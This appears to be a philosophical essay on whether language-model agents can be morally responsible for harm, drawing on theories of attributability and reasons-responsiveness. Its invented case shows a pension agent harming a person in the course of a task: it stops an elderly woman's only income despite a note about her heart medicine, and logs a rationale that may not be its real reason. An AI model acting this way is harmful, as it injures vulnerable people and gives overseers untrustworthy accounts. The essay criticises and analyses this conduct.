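# Whether AI systems have stable patterns of reasoning that could make them responsible for harm

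## What it means to trace a harm to an agent's way of reasoning

To be morally responsible for an action is to be related to it in a way that makes one a fit subject of praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible means crediting them with certain powers and capacities, and seeing their action as arising in the right way from the use of those powers. Normal adults may have these powers, while animals and very young children are usually thought to lack them. AI systems are a newer and harder case, especially those built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a text piece by piece. Companies and public offices now let such systems make decisions that can hurt people. The resulting harm may or may not trace back to something stable in how the system weighs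 considerations, in the way that an official's harsh decisions may trace back to his contempt for the poor.

### The pension case

In an invented case, a national pension office has put an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, in charge of its payments. The agent reads pensioners' files, writes letters and can suspend payments. It finds that a 78-year-old woman has logged in from an unfamiliar device two days after changing her telephone number. This is a weak sign of fraud, since most people who do both have bought a new phone. Her file also contains a note that the pension is her only income and that she uses it to buy heart medicine every month. The agent could telephone her or pass the file to a human officer. Instead, it suspends her payments, giving the reason in the log as "protecting the customer", and she cannot buy the medicine.

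Whether this decision was adequately justified depends on how strong the fraud signal was, how much a missed payment would hurt her, and what else the agent could have done. On those facts it fairly clearly was not adequately justified, because the agent could easily have made a telephone call and her hardship was on file.

The file gives little evidence of whether the decision came from a settled way of weighing suspicion against hardship. That depends on how the agent treats other pensioners, and on what it would have done with this one if the signal had been weaker or the medicine more urgent. A good outcome would not settle the question. If a thief really had taken over the account, the stop would have saved the woman's money, but the agent might still be one that gives hardship almost no weight. An agent that weighs hardship well on nearly every file might also have stopped this payment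 because the note about the medicine reached it garbled.

### Attributability, answerability, accountability

An agent can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. A man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but he may not be to blame if he had no reason to expect it. The pension agent plainly caused the stop. Philosophers mean several different things by saying that an agent was also responsible, and the differences matter a good deal for machines.

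An act is *attributable* to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values or way of judging. An agent is *answerable* for an act when others can properly ask it to justify the act. An agent is *accountable* when others can properly blame it, penalize it or make it repair the harm.

The contrast between attributability and accountability comes from an exchange between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf thought that tracing bad conduct to a person's values was a rather superficial way of holding the person responsible. Her example is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to be one too. JoJo tortures his subjects and is happy to be the sort of man who does. His cruelty fully expresses his values, but his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with it, so Wolf argued that blaming him may be unfair. Watson replied that attributability is not superficial,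 because an act can reveal what he called the agent's "fundamental evaluative orientation". But he agreed that accountability requires more. Holding people accountable means making demands on them and treating them adversely when they fail to meet those demands, which raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. Other philosophers, called attributionists, deny that there is a gap between attributability and accountability. They hold that if an act reflects the agent's judgments, blame is appropriate however the agent came to have those judgments.

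Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of responsibility needs answerability as a third conception. His example was a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thought that her love reflects who she is, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless because it does not rest on reasons. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, rejected the division and maintained that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith argued that the mother's love does respond to reasons, namely the history she shares with her son. Smith also objected more generally that if explaining a person's conduct by some feature of her were enough for responsibility, people would be responsible for what obsessive-compulsive disorder makes them do, which hardly anyone believes.

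This last objection also applies to the pension case. Something inside the agent explains the stop, but something inside a thermostat also explains why the heating comes on, so an internal cause is not enough for attribution. The stop must reflect how the agent evaluates suspicion and hardship. The case mainly raises the question of attributability in this sense, but answerability matters almost as much, because the log contains what looks like an answer. For Smith, an agent is answerable if it had reasons that others can reasonably expect it to defend, even if it never consciously reflected on them or cannot remember them. An empty log entry would therefore not by itself excuse the agent. The pensioner herself probably cares about accountability, since she wants her arrears and an apology from somebody. A finding about the agent's pattern of judgment would give her neither, and it would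 show that the agent is a proper target of blame only if the attributionists are right.

The agent's act was stopping the payment, but the harm is the missed medicine, so a further step is needed to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle that an agent responsible for one thing is also responsible for what that thing causes, provided that the agent meets the relevant conditions on knowledge. Roughly, this means the agent foresaw the result or could and should have foreseen it. Without the note about the medicine, the agent might be responsible for stopping the payment but not for the missed medicine.

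### Reasons that justify, reasons acted on, and mere causes

The word "reason" can refer to three different things, and someone who gives "protecting the customer" as a reason could mean any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the three using the examples of a finance minister and a murderer.

A reason that *justifies* an act counts in favour of it. For example, a minister has such a reason to introduce a sugar tax if it will reduce child obesity. A reason the agent *acted on* is the consideration that guided the choice. The minister may act on the obesity figures, but a corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it doesn't guide her choice. A cause that merely *explains* an act may neither justify it nor guide the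 agent. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so nothing justifies even his anger. His belief in Iago's lie explains the killing, but it isn't what he weighs, because he is thinking about Desdemona rather than his own state of mind.

Justifying reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Whether one ought to tell it depends on which reason is stronger. In the pension case, the new device counts slightly in favour of a stop and the medicine counts heavily against it. Philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody could have known should count. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch which, by an unforeseeable coincidence, burns the neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that he ought to have left the switch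 alone. A common response is that he ought to have left it alone relative to all the facts, but was free to flip it relative to the facts he had. It is more natural to judge culpability by the facts he had, so the agent in the pension case should be judged by what was in the file.

It is harder to find out which consideration guided the choice. Someone may have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that he will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. If asked why, he will probably mention the time, even if he did it to annoy the neighbour. The log entry is likewise a *stated rationale*, the reason a system gives for its choice. The reason given is respectable, but the entry would read the same if the agent had acted on an instruction to cut fraud losses. What people say they believe, even sincerely, also does not settle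 what they treat as a justification. Smith describes a person who sincerely holds egalitarian views and still takes someone's race as a reason not to hire her.

Some causes were never considerations for anyone. If the software had cut the file off before the line about the medicine, the cut would explain the stop, but it would not be a reason the agent acted on. We would learn almost nothing from it about how the agent weighs hardship.

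### Dispositions, and why one act shows so little

A settled way of weighing things is a kind of *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass, for example, is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Character traits also involve dispositions. According to *Character and Consistency*, a chapter on the psychology of traits, saying that a person has a trait means, among other things, that they are disposed to behave a certain way in conditions that elicit that behaviour.

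An object can have a disposition without showing it, or behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives examples of both. A glass packed in padding will survive a blow, but on one common reading it is as fragile as before, and the padding *masks* the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it *mimics* fragility if a man who hates styrofoam hears it being struck, rushes over and tears it apart.

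If a human officer in a pension office must approve every suspension, a harsh agent may never stop a payment, and it will look lenient in the records. If the office has ordered a suspension whenever two flags appear on a file, even a lenient agent will stop the woman's pension. A single stop is therefore weak evidence that an agent tends to put suspicion before hardship. Personality psychologists found a similar problem in people. Walter Mischel reported in 1968 that single pieces of behaviour correlate only weakly across situations, at about 0.1 to 0.3, but Seymour Epstein found in 1979 that averages over many occasions are very consistent. To learn about the pension agent's tendencies, an investigator would need many files that differ in the right respects.

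### How a language-model agent produces a choice

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token that might come next. It does this using its *weights*, often many billions of numbers set by training. In the first and longest phase of training, a program runs the model on text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's score. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including cruel text as readily as kind text.

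*Post-training* turns this text-predictor into a system an office could use. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on judgments by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on tasks where a program can check whether the model succeeded. Each round changes the weights again. The resulting model usually presents a fairly steady character, or *persona*, such as a helpful and careful assistant. If the pension agent has a general tendency in how it treats hardship, post-training is one obvious possible source.

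The pension office then adds its own instructions, which the model receives as text before the pensioner's file. The office might instruct it only to keep fraud losses down and treat customers fairly. The model's weights do not usually change while the agent is working. Whatever it "remembers" about last week's files is text that the surrounding software stored and supplies again.

Chance comes in when software turns the scores into an actual token. The usual method gives token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, the probability

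*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

and then draws at random. The *temperature* *T* is a setting that whoever runs the system can often choose. Suppose, to simplify heavily, that the whole decision hung on one token, with "suspend" scoring one point above "telephone" and nothing else in the running. At a temperature of 1 the agent would suspend the payment in about 73% of runs. At 0.5 it would do so in about 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero it would do so practically every time. In all three settings the weights, the file and the instructions are the same. So the woman may have lost her pension to a draw that would have gone the other way a minute later, and the log would not show it.

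Real decisions take many tokens, and a language-model agent commonly writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including that reasoning, so the reasoning can affect what the agent does. But the agent can also write a page weighing its options and then make the same choice it would have made without that reasoning.

The agent acts by using *tools*. It writes a command in a fixed format, such as one to look up a login history or suspend an account, and ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as more text. The agent repeats this process until it is finished. In the pension case, it might look up the device, write two sentences about risk, issue the suspension and only then write the log entry. The model would then be producing the words "protecting the customer" as a continuation of a text in which the payment has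 already stopped.

A *deployment configuration* is a model together with its instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings. If two offices run the same model in different configurations, it can treat the same woman differently.

### What attribution would require

A harm can be traced to an agent's way of reasoning only if that reasoning follows a stable pattern. If the agent stops the payment on Monday but telephones on Tuesday given the same file, it may have no settled way of weighing the considerations, only a rate at which it takes each action. It is less clear how wide a range of situations the pattern must cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* distinguishes consistent behavior over time in the same situations from consistent behavior across different ones. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who doubt that most people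 have broad virtues and vices, accept that people have narrow, "local" traits. An agent that is severe only about new devices would have a local trait. That could be enough to explain why it stopped this payment, though it would be a limited form of character.

The pattern must also respond to reasons. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing to be said for turning them on. He does it reliably, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason. An agent that suspended every account whose file contained a certain string of characters would resemble him. It would look more responsive to reasons if stronger evidence of fraud made it more likely to suspend an account, graver hardship made it less likely, and irrelevant changes of wording made no difference. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built their influential theory of responsibility around patterns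 of roughly this kind.

Finally, the pattern must belong to the system and not to someone acting through it. When a clerk stops a pension because the manual orders it, the decision reflects the manual's rules. But if the manual says only to "take care with unusual activity", and she stops payments where her colleagues would make a phone call, the decision also reflects her own judgment. The pension agent had vague instructions too, but the developer who trained it and the office that configured it both influenced how it interprets them. The tendency might therefore belong to the model, to the persona or to the whole deployment configuration.

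## Theories that ground responsibility in a pattern of responding to reasons

Many philosophers have given up the intuitive idea that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. On that idea, the pension agent's responsibility would depend on whether the agent could have telephoned the woman instead of stopping her payments. These philosophers look instead at how the process that led to the act responds to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential theory of this kind is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

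### From alternatives to the process behind the act

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published an example that persuaded many philosophers to drop the requirement that a person is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones is thinking about doing something. Black wants him to do it and can interfere with his deliberation to make sure that he does, but will interfere only if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Given Black's plan, Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without it.

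The pension office case can include an intervener like Frankfurt's Black. Suppose a second program monitors the agent and will rewrite its draft reasoning to favour suspending the payment if the draft starts to favour a telephone call. The agent settles on suspension without any help, so the second program never acts. The agent could not have ended up telephoning, but that does not help explain why it stopped the payment.

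Frankfurt's critics asked how Black could know what Jones was going to do. If earlier events determine Jones's choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If they don't determine it, he may still be able to choose differently. Jones also has at least one small alternative, since he could have given the sign that would have brought Black in. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replied that such slight alternatives cannot make anyone responsible. The mere possibility that something else happens, perhaps by accident, is different from an ability to do something else. Likewise, when a random draw decides whether a language model outputs "suspend" or "telephone", the other outcome was possible, but this gives the agent no extra control over what it does.

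Fischer and Ravizza use *regulative control* to mean the power to do an act or to do something else instead. They think responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which Jones has because his act comes from the right sort of process. *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (Fischer 1999) describes an agent with only guidance control as having control of his behaviour but not control over it.

Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to the act the *mechanism*. They apply their test to the mechanism because Jones himself would fail it. With Black in the background, he would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had. But his ordinary deliberation, without Black's interference, might well have led him to refrain if he had had a strong reason to. So they ask what the same mechanism would do in other situations if nothing interfered with it. Hypnosis and irresistible urges fail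 the test because they would produce the same behaviour whatever reasons there were.

### How responsive the process must be

A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if an agent using it would recognise every sufficient reason to act differently, and act on it. Responsibility can't require this much. Ordinary wrongdoers ignore sufficient reasons to behave better, so by this standard hardly anyone would ever be to blame.

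A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. This standard is too easy to meet. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone who would not buy a basketball ticket at $1,000 because of the price, but would buy it at $2,000. He responds to a reason in one situation, but he doesn't seem to understand why a high price is a reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets the weak standard in a similar way, although intuitively this is not enough to make him responsible.

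Their solution is *moderate* responsiveness, which sets a stricter standard for receptivity (recognising reasons) than for reactivity (acting on them). *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) sets out the definition. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an outsider could understand, given the agent's values and beliefs. The pattern should show that the agent grasps how reasons fit together, so that an agent who thinks $1,000 is too much for a ticket also thinks $2,000 is too much. But the mechanism need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation.

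The standard for reactivity is so low because the people we most want to blame are often those who understand why they should behave better but don't. If responsibility required regularly acting on reasons, callousness and weakness of will would excuse people from blame. Fischer and Ravizza also claimed that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that reacts to one incentive to do otherwise can react to any.

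This last claim is hard to believe. In Alfred Mele's example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces would leave his house if it caught fire, but it doesn't follow that he can leave it for his daughter's wedding. Following Michael McKenna, Coates and Swenson find it plausible that responsibility requires reacting to reasons in more than one scenario. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a much stronger standard of responsiveness.

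The receptivity condition can also be met by a mechanism that recognises reasons in an orderly way in general but cannot recognise the reason that counted against this act. If the note about the heart medicine were in Welsh, and the agent could weigh every kind of hardship but could not read Welsh, its general pattern would be a poor ground for blaming it. Patrick Todd and Neal Tognazzini have proposed a stricter standard of receptivity. At the least, the theory should require that the mechanism could have recognised the reasons that mattered in the particular case.

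### Running the test on the pension agent

As a procedure, the test goes roughly like this:

1. Hold the mechanism fixed. For the pension agent, this means keeping the same deployment configuration.
2. Change one fact in the woman's file that bears on whether to stop her payments, and leave everything else alone.
3. Record which facts the agent treats as reasons, and how much weight it gives them.
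4. Record what it does.
5. Repeat with other facts, and see whether the results form a pattern that makes sense.

An investigator might start with five changes.

| Change to the file | Effect on the reasons | What a receptive agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Without the medicine, she will be in hospital within two days | Stronger reason not to stop the payment | Give hardship more weight |
| She has used the "unfamiliar" device before, last year | Weaker reason to stop it | Give the login less weight |
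| The police report that a thief now controls her account | Much stronger reason to stop it | Favour a stop, and look for another way to pay her |
| The office must pay a large fine for each wrongful stop | A new reason, unconnected with her welfare | Count the fine as well as the hardship |
| The note about the medicine uses different words | None | Weigh everything as before |

Because the agent draws its tokens at random, the investigator should run each file many times. Suppose the agent stops the payment in 90 of 100 runs on the original file. In the hospital version, it writes that the hardship is now very grave but still stops the payment in 88 runs. In the version with the fine, it stops the payment in only 5. If what it writes is a guide to what it recognises, this agent ranks the reasons correctly but rarely acts on the ones that concern the woman. It then passes this part of Fischer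 and Ravizza's test, and resembles a callous official who knows what a stopped pension does to people.

A different agent might telephone when the woman needs medicine but stop the payment when she would end up in hospital without it. Like the man with the basketball ticket, it would respond in a pattern that is hard to understand, and an investigator would struggle to say what it treats as hardship. Another agent might stop the payment in every run of every version. It looks like this agent doesn't respond to reasons at all, but five changes cannot prove that, because weak reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the agent would act differently, and the investigator may not have found it.

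The hardest step is recording which reasons the agent recognises, separately from what it does. When a friend breaks a promise and then apologises, her apology shows that she knew she had a reason to keep it. The pension agent's written reasoning might also show that it recognised a reason, but only if the writing is faithful, meaning it reports the considerations that produced the choice. If the investigator looked only at how the rates change, she would miss an agent that recognises a reason but never acts on it.

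### Owning the mechanism, and being responsible for results

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Fischer thinks that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually during their moral education. A child comes to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people can fairly react to her because of those choices. This condition is partly about the agent's history and is meant to exclude people whose values come from brainwashing or similar manipulation.

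The pension agent would therefore have to believe that its commands stop real payments and that people may fairly object to it for stopping them. A language model can easily write that it believes both things. But it may write the opposite when instructed to play a different persona, so these statements alone are weak evidence that it sees itself this way. For Fischer and Ravizza, an agent that responded well to reasons but lacked these beliefs would not be responsible.

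The theory extends from acts to their results. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain in *Responsibility beyond Control* that an agent has guidance control over a particular result if it has guidance control over the act and can reasonably be expected to believe that the result may follow. This second requirement is close to Sartorio's condition on knowledge, which the pension agent meets because the note about the medicine was on file.

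The theory needs a further condition for results that could have come about in other ways. Suppose the woman's bank had independently froze her account on the same morning. She would then have missed her medicine even if the agent had telephoned, but the stopped pension would also have been enough without the freeze. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar case, in which three people each pour a substance into a lake, unaware of each other, and any two portions are enough to poison it. Fischer and Ravizza's condition on results seems to imply that none of the three is responsible, because no one of them made a difference. Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the act would have made a difference in some possible situation, though they admit that this may be too weak. On their suggestion, the bank's freeze would not excuse the pension agent.

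### Acts that express what an agent values

Other philosophers care less about control. They think an act belongs to an agent because it expresses something about the agent, but they disagree about what it has to express.

David Hume thought the pattern that grounds responsibility was a lasting character trait. In the *Treatise* and again in the *Enquiry*, he argued that actions are over as soon as they happen, and reflect on the person only if they come from something durable in the person's character. He used this to explain why we blame people less for what they do in haste than for what they plan, and why sincere repentance followed by reform can remove blame for an old offence. On this view, if the pension agent stops one payment harshly, this counts against the agent only to the extent that harshness is one of its lasting traits.

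On Gary Watson's early view, the pattern relevant to responsibility is a system of values that guides what a person does. An act is fully her own when her view of what is worth doing governs it. People often want things that they don't think are worth having. An addict, for example, may want a drug but see nothing good in taking it. Watson's view explains why hypnosis and compulsion undermine responsibility, since in both cases the person's values don't govern the act.

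T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith focus on judgments about reasons. Scanlon calls an attitude "judgment-sensitive" if a rational person would give it up after judging that there was no good reason for it. Fear of a dog, unlike hunger, is judgment-sensitive, because it should go away when you learn that the dog is harmless. Smith extends the idea to things we never choose. If I forget a close friend's birthday, my friend may fairly feel hurt, because what people notice and remember usually reflects how much they think it matters.

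George Sher drops the requirement that the act reflect a judgment about what matters. In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she deals with a problem at her children's school, and forgets the dog is there. She loves the dog, so the lapse doesn't show that she thinks it unimportant. Sher still holds her responsible, because the lapse comes from the combination of attitudes and dispositions that makes her the person she is.

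These views differ on a case where the pension agent had a tool for looking up hardship notes and never used it. On Watson's view, it would be hard to attribute the omission to the agent's values, since the agent never considered the woman's circumstances. Smith would ask whether failing to look reflects a judgment that hardship is unimportant. To find out, an investigator could check whether the agent readily looks things up when they bear on fraud. For Sher, it would be enough that the failure came from the agent's own make-up rather than a fault in the tool.

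They also disagree about how much of a pattern responsibility requires. Hume requires a trait that outlasts the act. On Scanlon's and Smith's views, a person who acts on a bad judgment can be responsible for it even if she never judges that way at any other time. Her other conduct helps us find out what she judged, but her responsibility doesn't depend on that conduct. Fischer and Ravizza fall in between. They don't require that the agent has done anything similar before, but the process behind the act must be one that would have responded to other reasons in an orderly way.

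### Knowing why this decision was made

None of these theories requires the agent to have a justification ready for the particular act. But a person who cannot find out the reasons for and against a decision may not know what she is doing when she makes it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use this point in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to argue that people who make decisions on the advice of an AI system often need that advice explained.

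Baum and colleagues' main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who chooses job applicants with the help of a program whose workings he cannot see. The program recommends rejecting a Black woman called April because of a bias against Black women. An organisation has vouched for the program, so Herbert has good grounds to trust it, and he rejects her. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not responsible for discriminating against April, because he knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating.

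The problem is worse when Herbert and the program disagree. Suppose he had put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or its choice may reflect the fact that people with April's qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, it is arbitrary whether he follows the program or overrules it. Baum and colleagues concede that he could sometimes compare his track record with the program's, but the two may be equally good, and it is often hard to tell whether a hiring decision was good. They also point out that he can't dismiss disagreements as rare exceptions, because the program can improve his decisions only when it disagrees with him.

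They think the best explanation for this purpose gives the program's reasons, though other kinds could work. It should state which facts counted for and against April, how much they counted, and whether any fact cancelled another. Suppose Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still can't tell whether the bribe counted against April or merely cancelled the credit she would otherwise have got for her degree.

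In the pension office, a human officer who approved the agent's suspensions without seeing its reasons would be in Herbert's position. She would know she was stopping a pension, but might not know she was doing so on a weak signal and despite known hardship.

This does not refute the pattern theories. Fischer presents guidance control as an account of the freedom that responsibility requires, and does not address the conditions on knowledge. Baum and colleagues suggest that their argument could be put in terms of responsiveness, since a person who cannot find out the program's reasons cannot respond to them. They use "the program's reasons" to mean the information that plays a certain role in producing its output, whether or not the program is aware of anything. Their argument is also about what makes the human responsible, so it does not imply that a program must be able to explain itself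 before anyone can attribute a decision to it.

Explaining even a single decision may require finding a pattern. For programs too complicated to inspect, Baum and colleagues propose building a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases, and using that model to identify the reasons. To learn why the program rejected April, one would look at how it treats similar applicants. The officer who wants a reason for one suspension would be relying on a small version of the test in the table.

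### Acts out of character

Suppose a nurse who has been patient with everyone for twenty years slaps a confused old man at the end of a double shift. Most of us would blame her, though perhaps less than we would blame a nurse who did it every week. Blaming her is hard to justify if blame requires a durable trait, as Hume thought, since she is not a cruel person.

One reply is that the slap does come from a trait, but a narrow one, such as a tendency to lash out when exhausted. Sher's fine-grained dispositions allow for this. But after any act, we can invent a disposition to do exactly that. The narrow trait explains the slap only if it also implies something about other occasions, for example that she came close to slapping people on other double shifts.

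Smith can hold the nurse responsible without appealing to a narrow trait, because the slap reflects how little the old man's dignity counted for her at that moment. Fischer and Ravizza can hold her responsible too, because her ordinary deliberation responds to reasons very well and their theory doesn't require it to do so every time.

This reply is harder to accept for language models. Suppose the pension agent telephones in 999 runs out of 1,000 on the same file, and stops the payment in one. In that run, an unlikely token near the start may have sent the agent's reasoning down an unusual path, and the rest followed naturally. The stop passes the test because the mechanism is extremely responsive to reasons. But a mechanism that can respond to reasons passes even if reasons didn't guide it in this run.

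An investigator could look at the rare stops together. If they cluster on files that mention a new device, the agent has a narrow disposition, like a nurse who is dangerous on double shifts, and the stop can express that disposition. If they are scattered at random, they probably don't express how the agent weighs suspicion and hardship, though the office might still have good reason to worry about them.

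### The psychopath

Philosophers often discuss a psychopath who reasons well about most things but cannot respond properly to moral considerations. He knows that other people forbid cruelty, as a visitor knows the local parking rules, but he does not see his victim's pain as a reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this figure is partly a philosophical construct, since real psychopaths are impaired to different degrees. He is still a good test of these theories, because he can predict what others will call wrong and behave well whenever it suits him.

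Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to at least some moral reasons, so whether a psychopath can be responsible on their account depends on whether knowing moral rules counts as receptivity. If he knows what morality requires but doesn't care, his defect is one of motivation, and he could well be responsible for at least some of what he does. Many philosophers, including Neil Levy and R. Jay Wallace, think his grasp of morality is too superficial to make him responsible. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert think he can be open to blame anyway, provided that he can reason in other respects. On their view, treating someone's pain as no reason at all is itself an objectionable judgment, even though he could not have judged better.

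*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses the case of psychopaths to argue against Fischer and Ravizza's account of the mechanism. It claims that psychopaths show that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems. If so, reacting to one kind of reason does not show that an agent can react to another. For example, an agent that telephones pensioners to save the office a fine has not shown that it could telephone them for their own sake. In the table, the change that adds a fine would then show much less than Fischer and Ravizza suppose, and the hospital version would matter more.

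An agent could also pass the hospital version in the psychopath's way, by giving weight to hardship only because its instructions tell it to treat customers fairly. An investigator could test for this by deleting that instruction. If hardship then stopped affecting the agent's decisions, the agent would seem to have been following a rule. This would be a serious objection for those who think responsibility requires understanding why hardship matters. Scanlon and Talbert could still attribute the agent's decisions to it, if they were willing to say that it makes judgments at all.

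### Degrees of responsiveness

These cases are hard partly because the theory sets a threshold, and agents can be well above or only just above it. Coates and Swenson propose that responsibility comes in degrees because responsiveness does. In one example, Marcia and Thomas have each promised to collect a friend from the airport, and each stays at home. Marcia is depressed and can hardly get off the couch, while Thomas is watching a film he has seen many times. Both would have gone out for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet the threshold, but Thomas seems more to blame.

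Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have had to change for each person to act differently. Thomas would have gone to the airport if the television programmes had been slightly worse, but Marcia would have needed a reason like the fire. They borrow from the philosophy of conditional statements the idea that some possible situations are closer, or more similar, to the actual one than others. The closer the nearest situation in which the mechanism acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the more reactive the mechanism is, and the more responsible the agent. The presence of someone like Frankfurt's Black doesn't add to the distance, because he plays no part in the process that actually produced the act.

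Receptivity also comes in degrees, because agents can recognise more or fewer kinds of reasons and fit them together better or worse. Coates and Swenson imagine a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old who rob different shops. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. The 14-year-old is less responsible because she understands the moral reasons against robbery less well.

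This would let us say more about the pension agent than whether it passed. One agent stops the woman's payment but would have telephoned if the note had mentioned hospital. Another also stops the payment but would have telephoned only if the minister had called the office. The first is more reactive, so on this account it is more responsible, assuming it meets the other conditions. That is strange, because the second agent is harsher.

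Coates and Swenson's view seems to imply that racists are also less responsible, because they may be poor at recognising reasons to treat people equally. They reply that a person who dulled her own sensitivity to those reasons, by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts, is responsible for having done so, and this leaves her responsibility reduced little or not at all. But they accept that a racist in the slave-owning South was somewhat less responsible than a racist today, because his surroundings made it harder for him to recognise those reasons. A language model did not ordinarily choose the training that made it insensitive to hardship, so it would normally be less responsible as well.

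This seems strange largely because "responsibility" can mean either attributability or accountability. As with JoJo, the second pension agent's entrenched harshness could make the stop more attributable to the agent while making the agent less accountable for it.

### Which process to hold fixed

Every version of the test requires holding the mechanism fixed, and the result depends on how we describe that mechanism. Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's *depressed* practical reasoning. If they had held fixed only her practical reasoning, we would also have to consider situations in which she is not depressed, and she might look as responsive as Thomas. If they had held fixed practical reasoning that ranks staying on the couch above going to the airport, no reason would have moved her to go.

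Fischer and Ravizza gave no general rule for choosing a description, and assumed that each case has a natural one. Critics of this approach have developed theories about the capacities of the whole agent, which need another way to handle Frankfurt's cases. It is fairly clear who the agent is in the case of a person, but not in the case of the pension office's software.

An investigator could describe the mechanism very narrowly, as the agent's reasoning from the point where it wrote "this looks like fraud". That mechanism would stop the payment almost regardless of what else was in the file. Or she could hold only the model's weights fixed and let the instructions vary, but then the mechanism could probably be made to do almost anything. If she wants to know why this office's agent stopped this woman's pension, the deployment configuration is the most sensible choice, because it will also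 decide the next file. But the instruction to treat customers fairly is then part of the mechanism, so she can't delete it to find out whether the agent would care about hardship without being told to. She would have to test the model under other instructions, and the results would be about the model rather than the agent as deployed.

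## Philosophical arguments about whether AI systems can qualify

Philosophers built their theories of responsibility for people, and could assume that people believe things, want things and know what they are doing. These assumptions may not hold for the pension agent. It might respond sensibly to every change an investigator makes to the woman's file without exercising judgment. Those who think AI systems can't be responsible usually argue that these systems lack something people have, but they disagree about what it is.

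### Consciousness

The simplest argument against AI moral agency is that only conscious beings can be moral agents, and AI systems are not conscious. A being is conscious in this sense if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like for it to be in pain or to see a red square. There is no agreed way to find out whether a machine has experiences, so it matters a good deal whether moral agency requires them.

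Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent need not be conscious. She takes a moral agent to be, roughly, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She thinks this requires four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. If something could have all four without conscious experience, it could be a moral agent. Action, for instance, is usually thought to require beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler gives examples of beliefs and desires that need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but may feel no longing for it. Semler says a moral agent does need access to information, so that it can use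 what it knows in reasoning and memory.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, though, so the examples show only that a conscious person can have a belief or desire without feeling it at the time. An opponent could accept this and still say that nothing can want a marker unless it can sometimes feel that things are going well or badly. Semler replies that Thea's desire comes from a wish to share her knowledge, and that this wish doesn't consist in a feeling either. This is a fair reply, but we are judging the case as beings who have feelings throughout our lives. Companies have no experiences of their own, and many philosophers count them as moral agents, but they are not clearly better examples because, as Semler points out, their members do have experiences.

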